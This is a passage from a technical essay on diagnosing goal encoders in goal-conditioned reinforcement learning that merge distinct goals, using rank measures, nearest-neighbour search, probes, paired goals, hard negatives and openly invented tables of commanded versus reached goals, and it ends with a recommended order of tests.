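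Other work suggests the opposite. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained with PPO earned more reward when their representations had higher rank. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's lead over a standard agent in a simplified version of Breakout was largest when its rank was furthest above the standard agent's, but the experiments can't establish that the higher rank caused the lead. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such measures also rise when an agent learns its task, so high rank can be a result of success.

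### Nearest neighbours among goals

To search directly for confused goals, an experimenter can encode a set of goals that covers the environment and find the closest other vector to each one. If the goals are images, the set should contain two images of each goal with different noise. If an image's closest vector belongs to a different goal, the encoder places images of those two goals closer together than two images of the same goal.

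Balestriero and colleagues describe nearest-neighbour classification as one of the three main ways to evaluate image encoders. The result is usually reported as an average accuracy, but for goals a list of the confused pairs is more useful. *Eyes Wide Shut?* similarly searched for pairs of images that one encoder confused, and used a second encoder to confirm that the images differed. In a simulator, comparing the true states can confirm that two goals differ.

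Goals given as coordinates have no noise to compare with, but the distance between their vectors can be judged by its effect on the critic's scores. If all vectors have length 1 and two goals have a cosine similarity of c, their vectors are √(2 − 2c) apart. Replacing one goal with the other can change the difference between the critic's scores for two actions by at most twice that distance. At c = 0.995 the limit is 0.2, so if the two goals need opposite actions and the critic ranks the actions correctly for both, the correct action leads by 0.1 or less for at least one goal. An error of that size in the score difference would be enough to make the agent choose the wrong action.

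Many of the pairs will be harmless because the same actions lead to both goals. In a maze, the experimenter can compute the shortest paths and keep only pairs that need different actions from some state. The 736 cells of the large ant maze form 270,480 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The search can only find look-alikes that are in the set, and no finite set contains every arrangement of cubes on a table.

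### Probes for single attributes

A probe is a small model trained to predict one attribute of the goal, such as the angle of a block, from a frozen encoder's vectors. Linear probes are the most common. Balestriero and colleagues recommend using small neural networks as well when a linear model can't easily extract the information, but warn that these can overfit.

Linear probes and small neural networks can give different results. On the T-shaped block task, Zhao and colleagues used both to predict the block's angle. With linear probes, the correlation between predicted and true angles was 0.884 for Sub-JEPA and 0.902 for LeWorldModel. With small neural networks, it was 0.990 and 0.989. Sub-JEPA's lower-rank code had kept the angle in a less linear form, though the linear result alone might suggest that it had lost some of it.

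Testing attributes one at a time can hide the complete loss of a combination of them. If x and y vary independently by the same amount and an encoder keeps only x + y, a probe can explain half the variance of each, even though (3, 5) and (5, 3) have exactly the same vector. Kakati saw this pattern. The readouts of all three factors got worse, but canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the combinations of attributes that the vectors predict best and worst, showed that the encoder had lost only one combination.

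Probe errors are easiest to interpret in the units of the task. On a floor 10 metres wide, a probe that explains 99% of the variance in position still has a typical error of 29 cm, which is too much if the agent must stop within 10 cm. An untrained encoder is a useful baseline, because a probe can sometimes read attributes from it.

A good probe score shows only that the information is present. In the robot-arm experiments, a linear readout could locate the object, but the feature distance still gave the object's position too little weight. Probes are therefore more informative about a policy that receives ψ(g) than about a critic or planner that uses a fixed formula to compare vectors.

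### Paired goals and hard negatives

An experimenter can test the comparison directly with pairs of goals that differ in a single attribute. For a robot arm, the block could be on the left in one goal and on the right in the other, with the arm in the same pose in both. The distance between the two goal vectors shows how much weight the encoder gives to the block's position, especially when compared with the distance for pairs that differ only in arm pose.

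The critic can then score the available actions from a state in which the two goals need opposite ones. For the toy robot at (3, 3), these could be driving north to (3, 5) and south to (3, 1). The test should require the right choice for both goals of a pair. A critic that ignores the difference picks the same action twice and is right for exactly one of them, so it gets 50% of single choices right but none of the pairs. A critic that guesses gets about 25% of the pairs. Scores below 25% are therefore a sign of merged goals rather than noise. (In a world small enough to solve exactly, the action gap measures the same loss over all goals.)

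Many environments offer no way to build such pairs. The contrastive task can then serve as a test if the negatives are hard enough. In Sokoban, an encoder could identify the true partner among random negatives from the walls alone. With one true partner and nine negatives from the same level, an encoder that records only the walls would be right 10% of the time. This test needs no labels, but even a perfect critic would score below 100% because some candidates will be false negatives. Choosing negatives from distant moments of the trajectory makes false negatives less common.

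### Commanded and reached goals

None of these tests shows where the agent ends up. For that, the experimenter commands each goal many times and records the first listed goal that the agent reaches. The table shows invented results for three agents, each with 20 trials per command:

| Agent | Command | Reached A | Reached B | Reached C | Reached none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
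| First | B | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First | C | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Second | A | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Second | C | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Third | A | 13 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | B | 2 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | C | 1 | 2 | 13 | 4 |

Each of the three agents succeeds in 39 of 60 trials, or 65%. The first agent treats B as A, so its results for the two commands are almost identical. The second agent gets stuck whenever the command is B. The third fails about a third of the time whatever the command, and its failures are not concentrated on any one wrong goal.

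The first agent's results for C serve as a control. None of those trials end at A, although some should if A were just a place where lost agents end up. A weaker tendency would need more than twenty trials to detect, but twenty are enough here because 18 arrivals out of 20 imply a true rate between roughly 70% and 97%.

When goals vary continuously and don't fit into a short list, the experimenter can record the final error in each attribute separately. A robot that matches the arm pose to within a centimetre but leaves the block 20 cm away has made a competent error, while one that misses both has probably broken down.

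Even a clear pattern of wrong arrivals doesn't prove that the encoder caused them, because a poor policy can also treat two commands alike. To check, the experimenter could continue training one copy of the agent with A and B as negatives for each other, and a second copy for just as long without those negatives. If only the first copy starts to reach B on command, the encoder's failure to separate A and B was the likely cause.

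### An order of tests

For an actual encoder, it makes sense to run the quicker tests first and use them to choose which goals to run trials on. Commanding every cell of the large ant maze 20 times would take 14,720 trials, whereas testing ten suspicious pairs would take only 400.

| Step | Test | Result that calls for a closer look | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variance | Near zero | Established practice |
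| 2 | Effective rank of each layer | A sudden drop, or fewer dimensions than the goals vary in | Established practice, but a weak guide to confusion |
| 3 | Linear and nonlinear probes | Errors larger than the task allows | Established practice for image encoders and world models |
| 4 | Nearest neighbours among goals | Different goals closer together than two views of one goal | Established method, with its use on goals inferred from the look-alike image search |
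| 5 | Goals that differ in one attribute | The critic prefers the same action for both | Inferred from the robot-arm experiments |
| 6 | Accuracy on hard negatives | Much lower than on random negatives | Inferred from Sokoban |
| 7 | Commanded against reached goals | One wrong goal dominates | Inferred from CoinRun and similar tests with a substitute goal |

The (|x|, y) encoder passes the first two steps, so a good result there is no reason to skip the others. Low effective rank also doesn't justify rejecting an encoder that does well in steps 3 to 7.

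If the encoder is still training, the experimenter should repeat the tests on saved copies, because Kakati's encoders lost information they had already learned. The experimenter should also repeat the tests after any repair, replacing any pairs that were added to the training data as hard negatives, because those pairs are no longer a fair test.
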